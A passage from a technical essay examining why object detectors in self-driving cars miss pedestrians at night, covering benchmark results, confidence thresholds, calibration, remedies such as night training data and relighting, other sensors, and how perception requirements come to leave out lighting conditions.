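The darkness of the test images probably matters as well. *DarkDriving* (2026), which pairs day and night images of the same places, reports an AP of 16.6% for cars at night from a YOLOv11 detector fine-tuned on its daytime images. The closely related YOLO11m of Mahin and colleagues, also trained only on daylight images, reached 65.2% for cars at night. Many of BDD100K's night images show lit city streets, so the scores in the table may overstate accuracy on unlit roads.

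Night scenes also differ from day scenes in traffic and location. To hold the content constant, Hashemi and colleagues used an image generator to turn daytime pictures into night ones. The day-only detector's score fell from 52.6% to 37.2%, close to its 35.4% on real night images. The score was similar, at 36.6%, when they used a generator trained on wildlife cameras, whose night images are mostly grey infrared pictures. Much of the fall may therefore come from fine detail that the conversion destroys, so the experiment does not establish that night-time appearance causes nearly all of the loss.

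Lidar results are an indirect check on the view that the night-time loss starts in the camera image. In *WorkIng*, a lidar detector scored 79.4 out of 100 by day and 81.6 at night on a combined measure of detection quality. The night test is missing some classes, which makes it easier, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the lack of a large drop at night fits that view.

### Which objects suffer most

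Mahin and colleagues also give results for each class. The ranges cover all five detectors:

| Class | Examples in training | Examples in night test | Fall in AP at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 2,000 | 22–34% |
| Person | 16,784 | 829 | 35–49% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 22 | 73–91% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 57 | 77–88% |

The number of training examples fits the ranking of vehicle classes at night better than vehicle size does. Many of the 139,549 cars in the training data were probably in shadow or under bridges, while a network trained on only 2,732 buses may depend on features that are visible only in good light. Mahin and colleagues suggest that networks still recognize cars well at night because cars are large and have a distinctive structure, but size can't be the main reason, since buses and trucks are larger and did far worse. The night test included so few buses and trucks, though,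 that their exact scores mean little. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks, and one more would have raised its recall from 23% to 27%.

The results for people are more reliable, and most of the loss comes from missed people rather than false alarms. YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% to 36%, while its precision hardly changed (75% and 74%). For cars, both recall and precision fell.

A comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues also suggests that wrong labels are a smaller problem than missing boxes. They ran a day-trained and a night-trained detector on the same night images. On average, the detectors agreed on about 15 boxes per image, and another 7 came from only one of them. They rarely gave different labels to an object they had both boxed, apparently about once in every 11 images. But some of the 7 unmatched boxes must be false alarms, and both detectors can give an object the same wrong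 label.

None of these results shows how performance changes with distance. Distant people are harder to detect because they cover fewer pixels, and benchmarks often exclude the smallest. The standard pedestrian test in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* includes only people more than 40 pixels tall. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, as in the earlier examples, a person 1.7 m tall is 40 pixels tall in the image at 85 m. That is about the stopping distance of a car at 70 mph, so such a test would exclude the people a fast car most needs to detect early.

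People within the class "person" also differ. Children are smaller than adults, and dark clothes reflect much less light than pale ones. Mahin and colleagues put everyone in one class, so their results can't show whether the detectors miss some groups more often at night.

### Large pretrained models

So far there is little sign that newer detectors built on vision-language models cope better at night, even though these models learn from huge collections of images with text. Those collections are far more varied than any driving dataset and should include many dark scenes.

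*Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review, gives results for clear days and clear nights. Without any training on the task, RegionCLIP, a vision-language detector from 2022, scored 4.0% by day and 2.1% at night. Its daytime score was too low for the drop to be informative. Two specialised methods scored much higher but also dropped sharply at night, from 56.1% to 36.6% and from 58.6% to 40.8%. According to the review, vision-language models adapt well to new conditions after further training but still perform worse than specialised methods.

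General models that answer questions about images also do worse in the dark. *SynDORBench* (2026) tested several at different distances and light levels and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. Many scored above 0.8 by day, but none reached 0.8 at night. Larger models weren't consistently better. In the Gemma 3 family, the smaller versions usually did best, although some mid-sized models looked more promising at night. *DarkQA* (2025) found a similar decline for indoor scenes, even for GPT-4o, the best model it tested. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

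### How low confidence becomes a miss

A detector can respond to a pedestrian and still miss her, because the car ignores boxes below a confidence threshold. The last layer adds up the evidence for a label into a raw score z, which many detectors convert into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z is the sum of the pedestrian feature responses minus 4 (all numbers are invented). By day the responses add up to 6, so z is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At night the same features respond at 60% of their daytime strength and add up to 3.6, so z is −0.4 and the confidence is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier detects the pedestrian by day but misses them at night.

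In the night picture used by Karbouj and colleagues, YOLOv5 found two pedestrians at a threshold of 0.8 and six at 0.5. The pedestrians it missed at 0.8 included two standing in the middle of the road. Darkness may not be the only cause of the misses, since the same detector found no pedestrians at 0.8 and six at 0.5 in a picture chosen for its heavy traffic.

The threshold can be lowered only so far, because a detector also produces many low-confidence boxes that contain no object. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, the detector output its maximum of 300 boxes in 44% of images. Almost all of those boxes had to be wrong or duplicates, and only a threshold keeps them from reaching the planner.

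Benchmarks allow more false alarms than would be acceptable in a car. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* plots the miss rate against false alarms per image and averages it over nine points between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. Its camera recorded 20 images a second, so even the strictest point allows one false alarm every five seconds, which would make a car undriveable if it braked for each one.

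A detector could use a lower confidence threshold only at night as a compromise, but the same threshold may let through more false alarms in the dark than by day, because lamps, reflections and noise also produce low-confidence boxes. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's precision for cars fell from 85% by day to 69% at night.

Choosing a sensible threshold is easier if confidence is calibrated, meaning that boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are correct:

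ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |share correct − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated detector has an ECE of zero. Mahin and colleagues found that three YOLO detectors came close, with ECEs of 0.016 to 0.021 in clear daylight and about 0.014 at night. Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector, were already badly calibrated by day and got worse at night. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.26, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58.

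The good ECE figures for YOLO don't reflect missed pedestrians, because ECE is calculated only from the boxes that a detector returns. At night, YOLO11m had an ECE of 0.014 but found only 36% of the people.

Many low-confidence boxes can also keep the expected calibration error (ECE) low when the confident boxes are often wrong. For example, a detector might output 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, all wrong, and 100 with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right. The confident boxes are wrong three times as often as their confidence implies, but the ECE is only 0.03.

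Good calibration doesn't prevent misses either. If boxes around dim figures are right 40% of the time, a calibrated detector gives them a confidence of 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 removes them all, including the correct ones.

### Labels that change from image to image

When two labels have similar scores, a little noise can change which one scores higher. In one image, Karbouj and colleagues' YOLOv5 detector drew two boxes around the same truck, labelling one "car" with 75% confidence and the other "truck" with 64%. A slightly different image a moment later could reverse the ranking. Darkness makes these reversals more likely because it weakens the features that separate similar classes and adds noise that differs from image to image.

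A tracker matches boxes in the new image to objects in the last one, usually by comparing positions. Many trackers also require the labels to match. If a pedestrian is labeled a cyclist for one image, such a tracker finds no match. It may start a new track under the new label and eventually drop the old one. The new track has no history, much as in the Tempe crash, so the software can't yet estimate the object's speed or direction.

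Even a tracker that never confuses two objects loses time. To avoid reacting to false alarms, a tracker may wait until it has seen an object with the same label in three successive images. If each image has a probability p of giving the right label, and the images are independent, the average wait is

(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) × p³) images

For p = 0.9 this is 3.7 images, and for p = 0.6 it is 9.1. At 20 images a second, the difference is about a quarter of a second, in which a car at 45 mph covers 5 m. Errors in the dark tend to persist from one image to the next, so the system would start tracking some pedestrians quickly and others much later.

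Engineers can reduce the problem by matching boxes on position alone and averaging the label scores over several images. The system then keeps a pedestrian's track and measured speed when her label changes. Neither step helps if the detector returns no box, which happened for most of the people in the night images in tests by Mahin and colleagues.

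## What reduces the night-time loss, and what that shows about its causes

A detector may miss a pedestrian at night because it was trained on too few night images, because it processes the image poorly, or because the camera collected too little light. Seeing which remedy works helps to tell these causes apart. If adding night images to the training set restores the score, the detector lacked examples. If new software finds more people in the same images, the old software was missing them. Neither remedy can make up for light the camera never collected, which requires a better camera or another kind of sensor.

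However, a small remaining gap between day and night accuracy doesn't prove that the camera recorded enough information at night. People usually label objects by drawing boxes on the dataset's images. A pedestrian who is invisible in the image gets no box, so missing her doesn't lower a detector's score.

### Night and twilight images in training

In 2024, *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, on five mixes of day and night images from BDD100K, with about 32,000 images in each. It then repeated the training with 2,400 to 4,300 dusk and dawn images added to each mix. The scores are mAP50:

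| Training mix | Day score | Night score | Night score with twilight images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All day | 72.4% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 70% day, 30% night | 61.5% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 50% day, 50% night | 65.9% | 65.7% | 64.3% |
| 30% day, 70% night | 58.0% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| All night | 42.3% | 76.3% | 76.9% |

The gap between day and night scores shrinks from 28.8 points with all-day training to 0.2 points with the even mix. But 6.5 points of that reduction come from a fall in the daytime score, because the night images replaced day images instead of adding to them. The reduction therefore overstates how much of the night-time loss is due to scarce data.

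Some of the night scores also look unreliable. BDD100K has 31,900 night images by the study's count, and the all-night detector trained on 31,890 of them. The night test used 5,000 images, so the detector had probably seen nearly all of them in training, which would inflate its 76.3% score. The night score also falls by 10 points when the share of night images rises from 50% to 70%, which is odd. Faster R-CNN shows the same drop on the same mixes. The study concludes that careful selection of images matters more than their number, but a quirk in how it drew the mixes is at least as likely to explain the drop. The rise from 43.6% to 53.3% when night images replace 30% of the day images is easier to believe.

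Adding twilight images to the training set raised the night score by 1.5 points for the all-day mix, lowered it by 1.4 for the even mix and otherwise hardly changed it. These results don't support the study's claim that twilight images improved performance "across the board". The images helped most in twilight itself, where the even mix improved from 60.7% to 71.0%. They also raised the all-night detector's daytime score from 42.3% to 49.9%. Part of any gain may come from having about a tenth more training images.

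In newer experiments, a larger gap between day and night accuracy remains even with night images in the training set. Pavlitska and colleagues found that adding these images cut YOLOv7x's gap from 10.1 points to 3.7. This suggests that a shortage of night training images caused nearly two thirds of that detector's loss on BDD100K's night images, which are mostly urban.

In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025), detectors trained on daytime images of road signs failed badly at night but recovered when the training set included night images. The study controlled for the number of training images, so the recovery did not come just from having more data. Detection worsened more than classification, and the study's own model still scored 71.4% at classification after training only on daytime images. But the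 day and night images came from different datasets, so unfamiliar cameras and streets may explain some of the failure.

Detectors trained on night images still miss many pedestrians at night. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on night images from EuroCity Persons, using that benchmark's average miss rate. Training on the full set of real night images cut the miss rate from 20% to 14% for Pedestron and from 19% to 16% for a YOLO model. More than two thirds of the misses remained. Some of those people would be hard to detect by day too, so darkness does not cause all of the remaining misses.

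### Turning day images into night ones

Night images are expensive to collect and label. An image generator can instead convert labelled daytime images into night scenes, so that engineers can reuse the original bounding boxes. But the generator can distort a small pedestrian, or move or remove one and leave a box labelled "pedestrian" around empty road. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, reports better results on BDD100K with converted images, but warns that an unconstrained generator can add wrong content and make the detector worse.

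George and colleagues constrain their image conversion with a second detector, which checks during training that pedestrians keep their shape and position. With converted images alone, the miss rate fell to 16% for Pedestron and 18% for YOLO. Adding real night images equal to a fifth of the converted set let Pedestron match its result with the full set of real night images. Adding only a twentieth brought YOLO to 17%, close to its own result with the full real set.

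A detector therefore learns a good deal from converted images about what night looks like. It probably learns less about people who barely stand out from the noise, because each image starts as a well-lit photograph and the check on pedestrians favours those who stay visible.

### Brightening the image first

Many brightening methods treat a pixel's value as the light falling on a surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects, then estimate the light and divide by it. Like higher gain, this division amplifies the noise along with the signal, so a dark coat is no easier to tell from the wall behind it.

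A brightened image can still look much better to a person, because people see little in very dark pictures. A detector works with pixel values, and one trained on night images has already learned to use low values. Brightening can even remove information if it includes noise reduction or pushes bright areas to the maximum pixel value.

Many networks that brighten images train on pairs of dark and well-lit images, such as the 9,538 pairs in *DarkDriving*. Their training score measures how closely each pixel matches the well-lit version. A distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that erasing her hardly changes the score.

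Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WTEFNet*, tested six methods of brightening night images before passing them to a standard detector, YOLOv10. On BDD100K, the detector's mAP50 was 43.3% without brightening and 43.4% to 45.8% with it. On nuScenes, a driving dataset with darker night images, one method lowered the score from 36.3% to 36.1%.

Besides brightening the image, WTEFNet divides it into coarse shapes and fine detail, so it can reduce noise without blurring everything equally. It also gives less weight to areas that are still too dark or too bright. It trains these steps together with the detector, which tunes them to improve detection and not just the look of the image. This raised the score from 43.3% to 48.9% on BDD100K and from 36.3% to 41.6% on nuScenes.

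Most of the gain came from the separation into shapes and detail. Without that step, WTEFNet scored 45.1% on BDD100K, no better than ordinary brightening. The step raised AP from 11.8% to 17.5% for small objects, which are often distant, but only from 37.5% to 38.8% for large ones.

WTEFNet and the plain detector received the same images, so the plain detector missed objects that the camera had recorded well enough to find. It is less clear how much of this weakness is specific to darkness, because Wu and colleagues tested only on night images and the extra layers might also help by day.

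Even with these gains, scores also remain lower in the hardest conditions than in easier ones. On the researchers' own images from Guangzhou and Shanghai, WTEFNet raised the score on rainy nights from 40.5% to 45.8%, still below the 47.8% that plain YOLOv10 reached on dry nights.

### Redrawing the scene with an image generator

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to redraw a dark scene as if it were evenly lit (*Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*). The generator has learned what objects usually look like from a large collection of pictures, and it uses this to fill in what the dark image lacks.

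On ExDark, a set of 7,363 photographs taken in poor light, a detector trained and tested on relit versions of the photographs reached an mAP50 of 87.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best rival method. The comparison doesn't include the original dark photographs, so it can't show how much relighting improved detection. ExDark also isn't a driving dataset. The lead over the best rival was about 18 points for cats but only about 4 for cars and people.

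In a driving simulation, a car using a detector trained only on daylight scenes drove five laps of a racetrack with about 90 traffic cones per lap. It hit 22.5% of the cones by day and 32.6% at night. Simple contrast enhancement didn't reduce the night-time rate (34.4%), but relighting lowered it to 24.6%.

That recovers about four fifths of the drop from the daytime rate, but the relit result had a standard deviation of 6 points, so the true figure could be quite different. Ordinary night training data might have worked as well, since the detector had never trained on dark images. Cones are also much easier to redraw convincingly than a person in a black coat.

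A generator can invent or erase things because its output only has to look plausible. Xu, Gao and colleagues found altered lettering and unnatural textures in some of the redrawn images. They warn that the generator could also shift an obstacle's edges, remove faint signs of one or add features that aren't there, but they don't measure how often this happens. Where a dark coat yields only a few electrons per pixel, the generator has to fill in the missing detail, and empty road is often the more likely result. The redrawn image would then look clear, with no noise to indicate the uncertainty.

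Relighting also lowered accuracy when the detector already did well on the original image. On simulated driving scenes, relighting raised mAP50 from 54.4% to 80.7% in fog but lowered it from 90.5% to 81.0% at sunset. The relit scores were close to 81% in all four conditions tested, none of which was night. This suggests that the generator's errors limit accuracy, whatever the original image looks like.

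The researchers therefore propose to turn relighting on only when the detector's most confident box scores below 0.3. This rule could fail on an ordinary street, because one well-lit car with a confidence of 0.9 would keep relighting off even if the detector had missed a pedestrian beside it.

It is also unclear whether the rule reduces collisions. At sunset, the rule resulted in 23.4 collisions per lap in a test that replayed recorded laps. For continuous relighting at sunset, the study reports 19.4 per lap in one place and 30.4 in another.

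### Using the sensor's raw data

The image processor discards some of what the sensor recorded, so a detector might do better with the raw data. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ROD, their dataset of about 25,000 day and night driving scenes in 24-bit raw form. Their detector had failed on unadjusted raw night images, so they added a small network that learns to spread out the brightness values.

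The network looks at a reduced copy of the image and chooses a power γ, to which it raises every pixel value:

new value = old value^γ

On a scale from 0 to 1, a γ of 0.25 turns a value of 0.0001 into 0.1 and leaves 1 unchanged, so it brightens dark areas far more than lamps. A second part of the network applies a different correction to each region of the image. Both parts learn only from detection errors, not from how good the image looks.

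Compared with ordinary processed images, the learned adjustment raised AP from 50.3% to 54.2% at night and from 52.1% to 58.7% by day, using separate detectors for each. The gap between day and night therefore grew from 1.8 points to 4.5. This suggests that losses in the image processor are not a main cause of the gap, because if they were, raw data should have helped more at night. The day and night tests used different scenes, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the processor appears to discard useful information in both conditions.

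Detector size mattered more than image type. On processed daytime images, a detector with about ten times as many weights as the small one scored 69.3%, which was 17 points higher. Raw data raised the larger detector's score to 75.5%, so the benefit of raw data was not limited to very small networks.

### Other sensors

If the camera has recorded almost nothing of a pedestrian, the car needs another way to find her. The main alternatives differ in what they still measure after dark:

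| Sensor | What it measures in darkness | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | heat from people, animals and engines | objects as warm as their surroundings; fine detail |
| Lidar | distance and shape | colour; heavy rain and fog; detail at long range |
| Radar | distance and speed | shape and colour, and so the kind of object |
| Event camera | changes in brightness, if there is some light | colour; objects that stay still in its view |

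Each pixel of an event camera responds only when its brightness changes, so the camera doesn't record whole images at fixed intervals. It reacts quickly and has a high dynamic range, which should help with a dark figure near bright headlamps. But it still needs some light, and it has trouble with things that don't move in its view. As the car drives, most of the street shifts across the view, but a person standing straight ahead hardly shifts until the car is close.

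Lidar can detect a person in complete darkness, but it may not collect enough points to classify the person as a pedestrian. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about 56 points at 50 m and 14 at 100 m. The camera in the earlier examples captures the same person in about 1,360 pixels at 50 m. Fourteen points can be enough to detect a narrow, upright object, but a signpost or tree trunk could produce much the same pattern. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system had lidar data on the woman for several seconds but kept changing her label.

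Lidar detectors can classify common objects, and the one in *WorkIng* did so about as well at night as by day. But lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light or whether a car's brake lights are on. The camera, which works less well in the dark, may still be needed to classify distant objects and anything that depends on colour.

Combining the two can rescue a doubtful detection. Suppose that the camera's detector draws a box with a calibrated confidence of 0.4, which a threshold of 0.5 would remove. Suppose also that lidar finds an upright object in 95% of boxes that contain a real pedestrian and in 10% of those that don't. If lidar finds one here, the odds that the box is correct rise from 0.4/0.6 to

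(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.95 / 0.10) ≈ 6.3

which corresponds to a confidence of 0.86. The car can now accept the box without lowering its threshold for everything else. If the camera's detector returns no box at all, there are no odds to improve, and the car has to rely on the lidar alone.

Extra sensors don't remove the need for night training data. *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) combined colour, thermal and event cameras on a drone and found that all three together worked better than any two. But a network trained only on daytime images failed on night scenes, even though thermal cameras need no light. A network trained only on night images did worse by day, and training on both gave the best overall result. Perhaps the day-trained network learned to rely on the colour camera, which works best by day, and kept doing so after dark. A drone looks down on its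 targets, so how much each sensor contributes may differ on a car.

The studies use different detectors, datasets and measures, so the gains in this table can't be ranked against one another:

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Measured gain at night | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night training images (Pavlitska and colleagues) | too few night examples | mAP50 from 50.4% to 57.1% | 3.7 points below day |
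| Night training images, pedestrians only (George and colleagues) | too few night examples | miss rate from 20% to 14% (Pedestron) | 14% still missed, part of it not due to darkness |
| Converted daytime images (George and colleagues) | too few night examples | miss rate from 20% to 16% (Pedestron) | 2 points worse than with real night images |
| Twilight images (*A Study on Data Selection*) | too few dim examples | between −1.4 and +1.5 points of mAP50 | 27 points below day for the all-day mix |
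| Brightening alone (Wu and colleagues) | poor use of the image | 0.1 to 2.5 points of mAP50 on BDD100K | unknown, tested only at night |
| WTEFNet (Wu and colleagues) | poor use of the image | 5.6 points of mAP50 on BDD100K | unknown, tested only at night |
| Relighting (Xu, Gao and colleagues) | unfamiliar appearance | simulated collision rate from 32.6% to 24.6% | 2.1 points above day |
| Learned adjustment of raw data (Xu, Chen and colleagues) | losses in the image processor | AP from 50.3% to 54.2% | 4.5 points below day |
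| Thermal and event cameras (*Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection*) | too little light for the colour camera | better than two sensors, day and night combined | still fails at night if trained only by day |

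## How requirements come to assume daylight

Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night. Its tests check it against a requirement, the written statement of what the system has to achieve. If the requirement sets a minimum recall (the share of pedestrians detected) without mentioning lighting, the detector can pass and still miss 40% of pedestrians at night.

### What the software relies on

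In the 1990s, the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how a requirement depends on facts outside the software. A requirement (R) concerns the world around the machine. Jackson, in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a lift controller, whose environment includes the floors the lift serves. A specification (S) covers only what the machine can observe and control, which means its inputs and outputs. Assumptions about the world (W) connect the two:

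W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S together. If the environment behaves as W describes and the machine meets S, the requirement R holds, but meeting S alone does not guarantee R. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) applies the same formula to systems that include trained models.

Take a car that travels at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s. Its software needs 0.5 seconds to respond, and its brakes slow it by 7 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

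16.7 × 0.5 + 16.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 8.3 + 19.8 ≈ 28 m

The three kinds of statement might then read:

- **R:** The car stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane.
- **S:** If the camera image shows a pedestrian in the lane 28 m ahead, the software recognises her and applies full braking within 0.5 seconds.
- **W:** A pedestrian 28 m ahead shows up in the camera image, and full braking slows the car by 7 m/s².

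S refers to the image because the software has no other access to the pedestrian. W must therefore include the link between the person on the road and the pixels, which depends on light. By day, a pedestrian in plain view nearly always shows up in the image, so an engineer may never think to write this part of W down. The argument from W and S to R then looks complete, although it rests on an unstated assumption that there is enough light.

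On an unlit road, a pedestrian in black may stay invisible until the car is 10 m away. The car travels 8.3 m before it starts to brake, and it hits her at about 57 km/h. The software has still met S, because no image showed a pedestrian at 28 m.

The braking assumption can fail too. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 43 m to stop.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies Zave and Jackson's account to machine learning, distinguishes assumptions that engineers describe too vaguely, assumptions that don't hold in practice and assumptions that stop being true over time. Assumptions about lighting can fail in all three ways. A team may write "normal visibility" without defining it. It may assume working street lamps on a road where one has failed. Or a city may dim its lamps years after the team tested the car.

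According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson consider requirements engineering complete once somebody has found suitable assumptions and a matching specification. The rest is largely a technical matter of building what the specification describes. An assumption that nobody has written down by then is easy to miss later, because the people who build and test the software work from the specification.

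### One requirement, with and without lighting

An engineer might turn this specification into a measurable target for the detector:

*The detector shall recognise pedestrians 28 m ahead with a recall of at least 90%.*

If 90% of the pedestrians in the test appear by day and 10% at night, the detector from the start of this section has an average recall of

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

The classifier passes a test with 1,000 pedestrians despite missing 45 of the 900 in daylight and 40 of the 100 at night. Almost half of its misses come from the night-time pedestrians, who make up a tenth of the test.

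The result depends heavily on the mix of images, which the requirement doesn't specify:

| Share of pedestrians who appear at night | Average recall | Result | Lowest night recall that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | pass | 0% |
| 10% | 91.5% | pass | 45% |
| 20% | 88.0% | fail | 70% |
| 50% | 77.5% | fail | 85% |

If 5% of the test images are taken at night, a detector that found nobody in the dark would still pass, because its daytime detections alone bring the average to 90.25%. A team could also turn a failure into a pass by adding daytime images to the test, without changing the detector.

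A version with lighting conditions might read:

*The detector shall recognise pedestrians 28 m ahead with a recall of at least 90% in each of these conditions: daylight; night with street lamps that give at least 2 lux at face height; night with no light except the car's own low beams.*

The detector now passes in daylight, but its overall night-time recall of 60% means that it misses the target on lit roads, unlit roads or both. If three quarters of the night-time pedestrians were on lit streets, a recall of 60% could mean 75% on those streets and only 15% on unlit roads. Rain, glare and dark clothing would need further conditions, and the list grows quickly when these are combined.

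Perhaps no camera on the market can reach 90% on the unlit road. With the second version, the maker would find this out before the car goes on sale, while it can still fit better headlamps or a thermal camera, lower the car's speed, or keep the car off such roads.

Even the second version leaves out pedestrians who are too dark in the image for anyone to label, because recall counts only labelled pedestrians. A stricter requirement would count everyone on the road, using lidar or a staged scene to establish who was there.

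### How lighting gets left out

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022. They interviewed 19 people, including product owners, test engineers, data scientists and safety engineers, from five companies that work on perception for automated driving and driver assistance. They found participants through personal contacts and open calls to the Swedish car industry.

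Operational design domains (ODDs) came up in every interview. One participant explained that a team can sort its camera images by the conditions in the ODD to see which are missing. But no team can collect data in every context, so sampling has to concentrate on the most common conditions. For many cars, that would favour daylight.

The participants mentioned night twice. One said that if a model performs poorly in some part of the ODD, such as at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from that part. This suggests that some engineers do look at night separately. But the team can only discover that it needs more night images by measuring night-time performance, and nobody has to do that if the requirement specifies only an average.

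Another participant suspected that annotators mark pedestrians less accurately in images taken on rainy nights than in those taken by day. Such errors would affect both training and testing, because both rely on labels.

The engineers also struggled to turn a goal for the whole car into requirements for its parts. One described starting from a target such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, then dividing it among smaller and smaller components. Another explained that the required accuracy of the labels depends on how the software works, so developers have to translate the requirement again at each step. With so many translations, the engineer said, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Developers could drop a phrase about lighting in this way but keep the percentage beside it.

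According to one participant, some teams start with a rough set of requirements and learn from real-world tests how the car should behave. A team that does most of its test driving during office hours would learn mainly how the car should behave in daylight.

Habibullah and colleagues report no case of a team leaving lighting out of a requirement. The claim that these difficulties lead to such omissions is therefore an inference, and the interviews can't show how common the omissions are.

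*Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems* (Jakobsson and Rohacova, 2024), a smaller study, reports the same weaknesses from interviews with ten people at a carmaker, its suppliers and research institutes. The interviewees usually wrote requirements for trained models as percentage thresholds, and found it hard to decide whether 90%, 95% or another figure was good enough. Companies further down the supply chain received less information about the car as a whole. A supplier who receives "90% recall" without the ODD cannot tell whether the carmaker expects that figure on unlit roads.

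The amount of data needed for testing also makes a single average tempting. If a detector finds every pedestrian in a test, 29 independent examples are enough to show with 95% confidence that its recall is above 90%. Showing that recall is above 99.999% takes about 300,000. A requirement with three lighting conditions needs that many examples in each, and those in the dark are the hardest to collect.

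With machine learning, developers can also build a detector without writing down what it should do. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) observe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that developers often treat the data as an implicit statement of the requirements, and warn that this is a problem for rare events such as accidents. If a dataset has few night images, the implicit requirements are mostly about daylight.

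### What the standards ask for

Several standards let engineers specify lighting conditions. Under SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, a carmaker can restrict a system's operational design domain (ODD) to certain times of day, but the standard doesn't specify which restrictions to choose.

ISO 34503 sets out how to describe an operational design domain (ODD). The standard's environmental conditions include illumination, which covers daylight, darkness and artificial light. An engineer who works through its categories is less likely to overlook lighting, because they have to decide whether to include unlit roads.

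ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera can't pick out a dark coat. Engineers following it look for conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Low light and glare are obvious candidates. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of safety work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Engineers have to derive requirements for a trained model and its data from the car's safety requirements.

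None of these documents sets a minimum recall for pedestrians in the dark. A carmaker could describe its ODD as "day and night" and test only average performance across both, and the ODD would still be well-formed. The description helps only if the requirements and tests treat each condition separately.

### Turning "all times of day" into data

AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a trained component is safe, shows how to do this. It begins with the requirement that the component identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 m from it. By the braking figures above, a car travelling at about 83 km/h can stop in that distance.

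Engineers then translate this into requirements on the model. One example requires an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying people in a defined area. Another requires the model to perform as required across the range of lighting it will encounter. The accuracy figure applies in the dark only when an engineer reads the two together, so a supplier who receives just the first again has a requirement that doesn't mention lighting.

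In the example, under the ODD, the vehicle operates at all times of day and the component should cope with changing light. The engineers next turn this into a data requirement that someone can check against a dataset: it must include images taken at all times of day and in four kinds of light (sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights, and urban street lighting).

The list doesn't set a minimum number of images for each kind of light, so a dataset with 10,000 sunny images and one from a rural road at night would meet it. AMLAS therefore calls for a further requirement on balance, and notes that a dataset can contain equal numbers of examples of each class and still be unbalanced in other ways, such as by environment.

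The same data requirements apply to the training images and the final test images. This keeps the two sets consistent, but a gap in the requirements affects both. The list in the example doesn't include dusk, failed street lamps or oncoming headlamps. If the engineers collected exactly what it specifies, the detector might never learn to handle those conditions, and the tests would not reveal the problem.

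In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to make explicit any assumptions that come to light during this work, either in the description of the environment or as additional safety requirements. For the car at 60 km/h, an engineer would either write "at least 2 lux falls on every pedestrian within 28 m" in the description or require the car to cope with less light. The rule depends on somebody noticing the assumption, and the AMLAS examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often engineers using the method would notice.

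### Requiring what a person could recognise

A list of lighting conditions will always be incomplete. Hu, Salay and colleagues propose a more general rule in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. If a change to an image doesn't stop a person from recognising an object, it shouldn't stop the detector either.

To make this testable, an engineer chooses a change that mathematics can describe, such as dimming the image or adding noise, and finds how far it can go before it affects human perception. The engineer then specifies what the detector must do within that range. For instance, the boxes and labels should stay the same when the image gets noisier, and a box should move with its object.

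Hu and colleagues tested YOLOv4, a detector from 2020, on one street image with added noise. A mathematical model of human vision predicted that people would not see noise with a variance of up to 0.067. Noise with a variance of 0.001 made the detector mistake a sign for a traffic light and detect a car it had previously missed.

The upper limit looks doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this kind of noise, a variance of 0.067 means a typical pixel is off by about a quarter of the full range, which anyone would see. The researchers list brightness as a possible change, but their experiment did not test changes in lighting.

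Another problem, shown by the newly found car, is that the rule compares the detector's outputs before and after the change with each other, not with what was on the road. A detector that misses a pedestrian only in the darker image fails, even though it would pass if it missed her in both.

Human vision is also a poor standard at night, because people see badly in the dark. If a driver can't make out a pedestrian in black until she is 10 m away, a detector that also recognises her only at 10 m satisfies the rule, even though the car needs 28 m to stop. The resulting specification is too weak to guarantee R.

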